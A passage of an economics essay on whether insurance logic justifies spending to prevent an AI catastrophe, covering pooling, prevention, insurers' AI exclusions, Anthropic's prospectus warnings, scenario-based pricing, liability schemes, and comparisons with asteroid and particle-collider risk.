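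People often treat a small probability as zero without working out whether it is small enough to ignore. Someone who says there is no chance of an AI catastrophe may have done the same. But in experiments, some people also paid far too much for protection, so strongly wanting protection isn't good evidence that it is worth buying either. Home insurance is also a weaker example of ordinary prudence than it looks, because mortgage lenders usually require it. Kunreuther and Slovic suggested that banks should also require disaster cover, since voluntary purchases might never be enough.

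### Payment after the loss

Insurance is useful because it moves money to situations where people need it most. The household pays a premium while it has $500,000 and receives $400,000 when it would otherwise have only $100,000. After human extinction, nobody would be left to receive a payment, so no policy could be worth buying. Leigh makes the same point with the standard economic formula for social welfare, which adds up well-being over time. He multiplies each year's well-being by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Extinction therefore removes every later year from the sum, whereas a recession lowers well-being for a few years.

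Money also has limits as compensation when there are survivors. A risk-averse person typically won't fully insure something irreplaceable, such as a family photograph, because losing it would be painful but wouldn't leave them poorer or make an extra dollar more useful to them. An AI catastrophe that killed a million people would cause both replaceable and irreplaceable losses. Payments could rebuild hospitals and support families, but they couldn't replace the people who died.

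### One risk, faced once

Another common objection is that insurers pool many risks, while humanity has only one future. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses like the one in the example, with independent fire risks. It should expect fires to destroy 200 houses a year, costing $80 million. In about 95% of years, the number will be between 172 and 228, and the cost between roughly $69 million and $91 million. If the insurer charges each household $1,000, it collects $100 million and can be confident of paying its claims. Pooling works much less well for floods, because one storm can destroy thousands of insured houses, and it can't work at all for a disaster that destroys everything in the pool.

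The objection shows that humanity can't buy insurance against extinction, but paying to avoid extinction could still make sense. In an online exchange about life insurance, one participant pointed out that a healthy 30-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying, yet may sensibly buy a cheap policy to protect their family. Another replied that the insurer has millions of customers and is managing a near-certainty, while an existential risk is a single gamble. The first answered, correctly, that the customer also dies only once. The household in the example would pay up to $1,607 even if it were the only household in the world. Pooling matters because it lets an insurer sell the cover for less.

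The critic's better point was that people buy insurance because each extra dollar matters less as they get richer, whereas most calculations about saving lives count the thousandth life as much as the first. If lives count equally, there is no equivalent of the doubling from $800 to $1,607, and the case for preparing has to meet the ordinary break-even rule without an adjustment for risk aversion. Gowers's calculation of eight million expected lives already counts lives equally.

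But the critic also said that saving one life for certain is better than an action with a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing. This doesn't follow from counting lives equally, because a 0.1% chance of saving 2,000 lives saves two on average. Someone can still prefer to save the one life for certain, perhaps because they don't trust the 0.1% estimate, but they need to defend that preference separately.

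Someone else suggested that humanity can make many attempts to reduce the risk even though it faces the risk only once. If a thousand independent projects each had a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. Real safety projects are unlikely to be independent, since many could fail for the same reason. If Marcus is right that safety work so far has produced no demonstrated solution, a thousand similar projects may be little more likely to prevent a catastrophe than one.

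### Prevention is the closer comparison

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways for a household to deal with a possible loss. It can buy insurance, make the loss smaller (self-insurance), or make the loss less likely (self-protection). For a house fire, these might be an insurance policy, a sprinkler system and new wiring. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies self-insurance and self-protection to whole countries seeking security. Work to stop an AI system from escaping human control is mostly self-protection, so calling it "insurance" obscures that it is useful only if it reduces the danger.

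Insurance can discourage prevention. A fully insured homeowner has less reason to replace old wiring, a problem economists call moral hazard. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, expected this to happen when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. Insurers that can observe this can charge careful customers less, and insurance may then encourage prevention.

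Prevention also raises a question that household insurance doesn't, which is who should pay. A household that buys fire cover gets the whole benefit of its premium, but one that fireproofs its house also protects its neighbors, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Suppose fireproofing costs $1,000 a year and is worth $600 to the owner and $600 to the people next door. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but the owner acting alone won't pay for it. Leigh describes human survival as a public good of this kind on a global scale. Each government benefits from whatever the others spend on reducing the risk, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

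### Why cautious people may spend less on prevention

People who are more averse to risk don't always spend more on prevention. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (a 1984 working paper, published in a journal in 1985) showed that greater risk aversion increases spending on making a loss smaller but may reduce spending on making it less likely.

Prevention costs money even when it fails. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, illustrates this with a person who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 on prevention cuts the chance to 35%, but if the loss still happens, the person is left with 70 instead of 100.

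| Choice | Wealth if the loss is avoided | Wealth if the loss happens | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 200 (35% chance) | 100 (65% chance) | 135 |
| Spend 30 on prevention | 170 (65% chance) | 70 (35% chance) | 135 |

Paying 30 for prevention changes neither the average outcome nor the variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average. Someone neutral to risk would therefore pay up to 30. But paying for prevention lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, so a person who especially dislikes risk when already poor will refuse it at that price. With logarithmic utility, this person would pay only about 27 for prevention but up to 72.5 for full insurance against the original risk, which is more than the expected loss of 65. Insurance is worth more to them because it improves the worst outcome, whereas prevention makes that outcome less likely but also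 worse.

A 65% chance is far from near zero, and the result often reverses when the loss is unlikely. Peter describes a proof by Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999) that a more risk-averse person spends more on prevention if and only if the probability of loss is small enough. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter reach the same conclusion for people who can also save money.

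The house example shows this reversal. If new wiring would halve the yearly chance of losing the house from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, someone neutral to risk would pay up to $400 a year for it, while the household with logarithmic utility would pay about $801. The household would almost certainly keep its house, and in that case it would hardly miss the money spent on wiring. How small the risk must be for the reversal to occur depends on the preferences of the people being compared. Still, the puzzle is a bigger problem for people who think a disaster is quite likely than for those who think it is very unlikely.

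Extinction also weakens the puzzle. Cautious people hold back because they would badly miss the money if the loss happened anyway, but nobody would miss money after extinction. Peter discusses a similar case, in which a client pays a lawyer only if the lawyer wins. If the person in the table had to pay for prevention only when the loss was avoided, someone neutral to risk would pay up to about 46, while a cautious person with logarithmic utility would now pay more, up to about 55. Extinction isn't exactly like this, because people would still have given something up in the years before it. The comparison also fails for catastrophes that leave survivors, because a country that had spent its reserves on failed prevention would have less left for rebuilding. That is a reason to keep some money for resilience.

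Peter cites Briys and colleagues (1991), who found that the link between risk aversion and prevention becomes even less clear when the protective measure might fail. AI safety research might also fail, so opposition to a safety program is weak evidence that a person is reckless or thinks a catastrophe has a near-zero chance. An opponent may share the supporters' fear of a catastrophe but prefer to save the money for dealing with one.

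The house comparison still shows that a loss need not be likely for protection to be worth buying. The household in the example has a 94% chance of keeping its house for 30 years, yet new wiring at $700 a year would still be a good purchase. But if the yearly chance of losing the house were 1 in a million, halving it would be worth only about 40 cents a year. We can't tell which of these cases is closer to AI from the fact that people insure their houses.

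## How insurers treat the risk of an AI catastrophe

Many American insurers have begun excluding AI from their policies, and in October 2026 Anthropic told investors that its own insurance might not cover a catastrophic incident. Although insurers estimate risks for a living and lose money when they get them badly wrong, these exclusions don't necessarily show that they consider a catastrophe likely. An insurer can have good reasons to refuse a risk that it considers very unlikely, because it has to be able to pay if the loss happens. Whether it can pay depends heavily on how many customers would claim at once.

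### Losses that arrive together

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital that the chance of a year's losses exceeding what it can pay is no more than 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

The insurer in the earlier example covers 100,000 houses, each worth $400,000 and with a 1 in 500 chance of destruction in any year. The expected loss is the same in every row of this table, but the sum the insurer must be able to pay varies greatly.

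| Cause of the losses | Expected loss per year | Loss in the 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fires | $80 million | About $95 million |
| A flood with a 1 in 100 chance that destroys 20,000 of the houses | $80 million | $8 billion |
| A flood with a 1 in 500 chance that destroys all of them | $80 million | $0 |

Premiums cover the expected $80 million, and investors' capital has to cover the rest, which is about $15 million for the fires and $7.9 billion for the smaller flood. If investors want 6% a year on top of a safe return, the capital adds $9 to each household's premium for fire cover and about $4,750 for flood cover. The household in the earlier example would pay at most $1,607, so the insurer can sell it fire cover at a profit but can't sell it flood cover, although the two losses are equally likely.

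The larger flood would bankrupt the insurer, but taken alone it requires no capital because its yearly chance is below 1 in 200. An AI catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would also be left out of the calculation.

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can make flood cover affordable by spreading it over many places. Suppose a reinsurer covers ten towns like the one in the second row, on different rivers that flood independently. The chance of two or more floods in one year is about 0.4%, so the 1-in-200-year loss is still one $8 billion flood. Ten times as many households share the cost of the capital, so the premium falls to about $1,230, which the household would gladly pay. If one storm could flood all ten towns, the saving would disappear.

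Insurers can also pass rare losses to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors hand over money for a few years and earn more interest than a safe bond would pay. If a specified disaster happens, such as a hurricane of a certain strength, the insurer keeps the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

When none of this works, insurers add an exclusion, a clause that denies coverage for a particular cause of loss. Home insurance has long excluded war and nuclear accidents, because either could destroy thousands of houses at once. Excluding nuclear accidents does not imply that they are likely.

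AI could cause many insured losses at once, as a single storm can. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that businesses in every industry are adopting AI, so its risks are not limited to one sector. If thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, one flaw could produce claims from hospitals, banks and factories in several countries in the same week. A reinsurer could not then offset losses in one place with premiums from another.

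### Exclusions and Anthropic's warning

State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, as LaPorte reports in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those approved. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes four policies to strengthen the market for AI insurance.

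Much of the new wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, a private body that drafts the standard forms underlying about 82% of American property and casualty policies. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the office introduced two optional exclusions for injury, property damage, defamation and copyright infringement linked to generative AI output. The exclusions began taking effect in January 2026. Some insurers have gone further, such as Berkley, which introduced "absolute" AI exclusions for policies that protect company directors and policies that cover professional mistakes.

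The standard exclusions are optional, however, and startups have begun selling AI cover, so "retreat" is too strong a word for the whole market. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about each claim. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at a critical AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but did not specify which, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

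Three of those four are ordinary business losses, as are most of the claims insurers have seen. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, a very short record compared with the one for house fires. It contains nothing close to a catastrophe.

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. The company told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to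 EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss unrelated to catastrophe. Some of the company's promises to compensate others also have no upper limit.

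The filing is good evidence that Anthropic can't buy enough cover for the worst incidents, but weak evidence that it expects one. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a risk it knew about. Anthropic was unusually thorough, devoting 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One of those risks is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic's staff have given the public the same warning, but the filing doesn't attach a probability to it, so it doesn't help a reader choose between 0.01% and 10%.

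### What a refusal to insure reveals

An insurer that deliberately excludes an AI catastrophe from its cover presumably doesn't consider the chance to be exactly zero. If it were certain the catastrophe could not happen, it could sell the cover and collect premiums without ever paying a claim. Concluding more than this is risky, because an insurer may refuse to cover a catastrophe of almost any probability if the losses would be very large and hit many policyholders at once.

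An insurer's ignorance can have the same effect. Suppose a developer is confident that its yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $1 million, so the developer might pay a little more than that for cover. The insurer can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and considers the two equally likely. That makes the expected loss $50.5 million by the insurer's estimate, and the sale falls through even though the insurer thinks there is an even chance that the developer is right. The insurer must also worry that the developers keenest to buy know something alarming about their own systems.

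In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) identify the lack of historical data as the main obstacle to insuring AI. One reader commented that insurers "have already done the math" and refused the risk, then added that nobody can insure what they can't quantify. These remarks conflict because if insurers can't quantify the risk, their refusal isn't the result of a calculation, and outsiders can't infer a probability from it.

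Terrorism insurance is a useful precedent. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers often covered terrorism without charging separately for it. Afterwards, many refused to cover it. Any one American's chance of dying in an attack was tiny, according to Mueller and Stewart's figures, but insurers had learned how large a single attack could be and had little idea how often to expect another.

Insurers' behavior provides no evidence about the chance of human extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer would save nothing by excluding extinction from its coverage. The insurance market therefore doesn't support a near-zero estimate or an estimate of 10%.

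### Carpenter's method for catastrophes nobody has seen

If past losses are too few to price AI risk, insurers could instead price imagined losses. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, set out a method for this in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts can't give a probability to the third kind, so the aim is to imagine as many catastrophes as possible before they happen.

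Scenario writers begin by describing one catastrophe in detail, including who acts, in what order and what could have stopped them. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people that morning. Underwriters, the insurance staff who decide what to charge for a risk, then use the description to estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine these figures with estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened, publish the result and commission another scenario. The underwriters should be independent of the writers, which presumably makes them less likely to overestimate an event's probability because its description is vivid.

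The mathematical model comes from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each costs a random amount with an average of ξ. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average cost. Adding observed catastrophes (O) to imagined ones (I) gives

λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I

An analyst who relies on experience notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk, and so underestimates the total by (1 − π) λ_I ξ_I.

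Suppose familiar kinds of AI incident cost an average of $500 million a year. Scenario writers then describe a $50 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster, and underwriters put their yearly chances at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, respectively. These disasters add $500 million and $1 billion to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $2 billion. Without the scenarios, an analyst who thought of only a fifth of that added risk would estimate $800 million.

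This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. *Dark Speculation* allows for errors in their loss figures but assumes that these cancel out, though it concedes that nobody can check the figures against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. For very small probabilities, the errors may not cancel. If the true chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is one in a million, the underwriters have overstated the expected loss by almost $1 billion a year, and no underestimate could be as large, because a probability can't fall below zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasters also applies to underwriters, since experience with hurricanes may not make them good at judging AI.

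The chance of a specific attack happening on a specific morning is practically zero, so underwriters have to price a whole group of similar attacks. If two scenarios belong to the same group, adding them counts the same danger twice. *Dark Speculation* also acknowledges in a footnote that people who have imagined many disasters may underestimate the ones they have missed.

Still, the method has an advantage over asking people for a single p(doom). It produces separate figures for separate events, so a person who considers extinction almost impossible can learn that a $50 billion accident is fairly likely. Readers can also dispute individual steps in a scenario, and blocking one of those steps is a possible safety measure.

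### An exercise borrowed from terrorism insurance

In their August 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues call on the US government to run an exercise of this kind for AI every year, as it already does for terrorism. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after insurers had pulled back from covering terrorism. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the terms renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. The Treasury later recovers much of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums, unless the losses were very large, in which case taxpayers bear much of the cost.

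In 2016 the Treasury added an annual "data call", in which it describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer calculates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and disability claims, and how much of them it and the government would each pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. In 2023, 57 firms took part in the scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

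In the data call, insurers report the size of a loss but not its probability, so more than a decade of practice has not tested the hardest step in *Dark Speculation*. The size is still useful, even to someone who distrusts every probability, because it is the *L* in the break-even rule. In one modeled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. If an AI version cost $7 million a year and led to changes that cut the chance of a $240 billion disaster by a tenth, it would break even if the yearly chance of that disaster were about 1 in 3,400, before counting the cost of the changes.

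Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off other catastrophes, whereas the terrorism scenarios are narrow, but they argue that many of the consequences would be familiar. A power cut costs a factory about the same whether a person or an AI system caused it, so insurers can reuse what they know. The argument is convincing for cyberattacks and epidemics, but not for a permanent loss of human control, which resembles nothing insurers have priced.

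They also argue that terrorism looked uninsurable in 2001, yet terrorism insurance is now a thriving industry. The data call can explain little of that change, because the government began sharing losses 14 years before the first data call. The industry also hasn't faced another attack on the scale of September 11. A loss of $240 billion would leave at least $140 billion outside the government's scheme.

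Carpenter and colleagues expect an official exercise to reduce panic about AI, not spread it as some critics fear, because underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible disasters. Underwriters could do that under the full method in *Dark Speculation*, but not in an exact copy of the terrorism exercise, which gives insurers nowhere to record that a scenario is implausible. The public would then see only the enormous loss.

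### Other ways to make someone pay

Insurance cannot cover extinction, so at most it can make developers more careful. For smaller catastrophes, it matters who pays and whether those who pay can also reduce the danger.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory liability insurance. He says that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors, whereas an insurer would risk its own money on its assessment. Developers could lower their premiums by showing that their systems were safer. This incentive weakens for the largest disasters. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no reason to charge extra for the risk of the larger disaster.

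Developers could instead own an insurer together. American nuclear utilities own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to their plants and can demand more money from every member after a large loss. Members of an AI mutual would have a reason to inspect one another, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer does. But very few companies build the most capable models, which limits how much a mutual could raise. Five members contributing $2 billion each could cover at most $10 billion in losses. The members would also get into trouble at the same time. Ortutay reports that Anthropic considers itself exposed to a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI, so a mutual might have to ask its members for money just as their customers and investors were leaving.

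Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside investors. Suppose a developer sells $500 million of bonds and pays investors 5% a year above a safe return, which comes to $25 million a year. If better safety persuaded investors to accept 3%, the developer would save $10 million a year. But the bonds need a trigger that everyone can verify, and measuring a hurricane's wind speed is much easier than establishing that an AI system caused a financial crash. Investors also like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices, whereas an AI catastrophe could cause losses on both the bonds and shares. The bonds' price would not indicate the risk of extinction, because an investor who expected everyone to die before the bond matured would gain nothing by demanding a higher return.

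Nuclear power is the usual model for a government backstop. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. After a larger accident at any plant, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, creating a pool of roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Operators therefore have good reason to watch each other, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they founded an institute that inspects all their plants. The scheme's weakness is that damage can exceed the cap. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, several times the size of the American pool. Under a similar scheme for AI, the public would bear the cost of the worst disasters. A developer that considers such a disaster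 almost impossible would give up very little by accepting liability without a cap.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a fee in advance, based on the estimated extinction risk from its work. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. For extinction, the scheme works as a tax on risk, although Trout presents it as a form of insurance. A developer could lower its fee only by convincing the experts that it had become safer.

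This design depends on the probability far more than the others do. At $9 million per statistical life, the deaths of 8.3 billion people would be a loss of about $75 quadrillion. A yearly chance of one in a million would mean fees of $75 billion a year across the industry. At 1 in 10,000, the fees would be $7.5 trillion, which would amount to a ban because no industry could pay it. Valuing humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion instead would make both fees 75 times lower, and a probability of exactly zero would mean no fee. The fee would also give developers a reason to move to a country that didn't impose it.

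Weil has suggested using the courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. If an AI system caused a small disaster that could easily have been much larger, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger one. A small disaster would leave evidence and survivors who could sue. The threat of damages would do less to prevent a catastrophe that came without smaller accidents first.

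### Whether insurance would make developers careless

Moral hazard is the most serious objection to insuring developers, and there is evidence for it. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American car insurance laws and found that traffic deaths rose when the laws led more drivers to buy insurance. The 2008 financial crisis involved much larger sums. Insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage securities that they couldn't properly assess. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, the guarantees made those securities more attractive to investors around the world.

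Insurance can also prevent accidents if riskier customers pay more. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White examined leaks from underground fuel tanks. Many American states ran public funds that paid for cleanup regardless of a tank's condition. When one state closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. This happened because insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, and owners replaced or closed them.

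This is a reason to prefer AI insurance schemes that charge dangerous developers more, and to be wary of a government guarantee at a flat price. But the fuel-tank insurers could look up a tank's age and construction, and nobody has an equally reliable way to tell which of two AI models is more likely to cause a disaster. Until someone does, an AI insurer could end up more like the firms that guaranteed mortgage securities.

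Moral hazard hardly applies to extinction itself, since no payout could make a developer's staff indifferent to their own deaths. It could still matter indirectly if cover for smaller accidents encouraged a company to move faster and that made extinction more likely. The new exclusions encourage caution instead, because a business without cover bears its own losses from AI. Allen considers that a problem because it could slow the adoption of AI, but people who want companies to be more careful may consider it an advantage.

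## Asteroids and particle colliders: what stands behind a near-zero estimate

Insurers struggle to price an AI catastrophe because none has happened. Scientists faced a similar difficulty with two physical dangers, a large asteroid hitting Earth and a particle collider destroying it, and concluded that both are very unlikely. Astronomers reached that conclusion by finding asteroids and calculating their paths. Physicists had no collider disasters to count, so they relied on theory and on evidence from space. An estimate that rests on an argument, as the collider estimate does, can't be more reliable than the argument, and this limit matters to anyone with a near-zero estimate of AI risk.

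### How often asteroids hit

The damage from an asteroid impact depends heavily on the asteroid's size. In February 2013 an object 18 meters across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. An asteroid about 10 kilometers across probably killed off the dinosaurs. Governments pay special attention to objects at least 140 meters across, which can devastate a region.

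Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated how often one of these hits Earth. They generated five million realistic but imaginary orbits and used a NASA service to follow each for 150 years. Three of the objects hit Earth, a rate of 4 hits a year for every billion objects. About 22,800 real objects are that large, so the chance of an impact is about 9 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 11,000. With only three hits, one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate by a third. Two other recent studies put the chance at 4 in 100,000 a year. Over an average lifetime of 71 years, these rates give a 0.3% to 0.6% chance of an impact, though many impacts would fall in the ocean or on empty land.

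Asteroids a kilometer or more across are much rarer. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) put their number at about 981 and concluded that astronomers had found 90% of them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 meters by 2020. NASA missed the deadline and had found about 45% by April 2025, up from 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

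Applying the rate from Nugent and colleagues to both sizes gives a rough idea of how much the searching has achieved.

| Size | Estimated number | Yearly chance of impact before any search | Share found | Yearly chance from objects not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 meters or more | 22,800 | 9 in 100,000 | 45% | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1 kilometer or more | 981 | 4 in 1 million | 90% | 4 in 10 million |

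The last column is lower because no object astronomers have found has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. For kilometer-sized asteroids, the survey cut the estimated risk tenfold, although nobody had changed any asteroid's path. If astronomers had instead found one on a collision course, the estimate would have risen to near certainty, and the survey would have been worth far more than it cost.

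Astronomers also have good reason to think undiscovered objects resemble the known ones. A 1958 estimate for objects over 130 meters was 4.6 in 100,000 a year, close to the recent figures despite the discoveries since. Nugent and colleagues name one possible exception, objects from outside the solar system, because astronomers knew of only two and surveys might systematically miss others.

### The asteroid that reached 3%

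In late 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 meters across, on an orbit that might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The chance soon passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts governments. IAWN had never sent such an alert before, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. These are the figures from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025):

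| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| January 27 | 1.2% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 23 | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency had expected the number to rise at first. Astronomers start with a wide region where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and better observations shrink it (ESA, 2025). Suppose the region is a strip 100 Earths long and every position in it is equally likely. If Earth is in the strip, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations can then shrink the strip until Earth is outside it, and the chance falls to zero.

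The asteroid's orbit stayed the same while the estimate rose, so people who thought the danger was growing had misunderstood the number. An estimate of 3.1% already implies a 97% chance that further observations will bring it down to about zero.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view in the spring of 2025. Astronomers observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope on February 18 and 26, 2026, and ruled that out too. NASA (2026) expects it to pass 21,200 kilometers from the Moon's surface and sees no significant risk to Earth for the next century. The Webb team also calculated that if an asteroid only 10 meters across had been on the same path, Webb could have ruled out an Earth impact before the object became too faint to see, but telescopes on the ground could not have, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST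 Observations Show* (2026).

### What a measured risk is worth spending on

Finding an asteroid early is useful only if someone can do something about it. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. The crash changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimeters per second and the length of its orbit around Didymos by 33 minutes. A speed change that small shifts an asteroid's position by only about 80 kilometers in a year, and Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers. Orbital motion can roughly triple that shift, but a spacecraft like DART would still have to strike years or decades before the asteroid was due to reach Earth. In the break-even rule, *f* is close to zero without a survey and may be high with one.

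NASA's planetary defense budget was $296.7 million in 2024, and the agency requested $304.2 million for 2026 (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025). Most of the request is for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due for launch by June 2028 at a total cost of $1.6 billion. Searching with existing telescopes and related research cost $41 million in 2025. Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*). A committee bill for 2027 would provide another $283.7 million (American Geophysical Union, 2026).

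Because astronomers have measured the risk, anyone can check whether the telescope is worth its price. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) projects that the telescope will help raise the share of 140-meter objects in the catalog from 38% to 76% within five years. At 4 to 9 impacts per 100,000 years, there is a 0.15% to 0.35% chance that one of the additional objects will hit Earth over the next century. If early warning prevented all the harm from those impacts, the telescope would break even at an average loss of about $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion per impact, including deaths. That average seems plausible, since an ocean impact might cause no losses and a direct hit on a large city could cause more. A program a hundred times as expensive would need an average loss of $50 trillion to $100 trillion, approaching a full year of world output, which only the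 rare largest impacts could cause.

The survey also lets governments postpone the most expensive measures until they have a particular object and a date to plan for. Without it, a cautious government might keep deflection spacecraft ready for an asteroid that could appear at any time. A government that had ordered a mission against 2024 YR4 on February 18, 2025 would have wanted to cancel it within the week.

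Measurement therefore makes modest spending defensible, but it doesn't fully explain why spending has been so low. The Inspector General found that NASA never funded the search well enough to meet the 2020 deadline. Planetary defense had to compete for money with missions such as the Mars rovers, and in May 2025 its office had one full-time civil servant. NASA's plans also showed the budget falling to $81 million in 2028, after NEO Surveyor's scheduled launch, with no new mission to follow.

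### Strange matter and black holes

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might destroy the planet. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and there was no long record of safe experiments at the new energies. Similar fears arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European physics laboratory, built to reach seven times the energy of its nearest rival.

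The worry at Brookhaven was mainly about strange matter. Ordinary atomic nuclei contain up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain strange quarks. Some physicists had suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter and that colliders might produce small, negatively charged clumps of it. If both ideas were right, a clump could attract nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the Earth. A more exotic fear was that a collision could shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

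Physicists answered with the cosmic-ray argument, which Hut and Rees first made in 1983. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed the Moon already.

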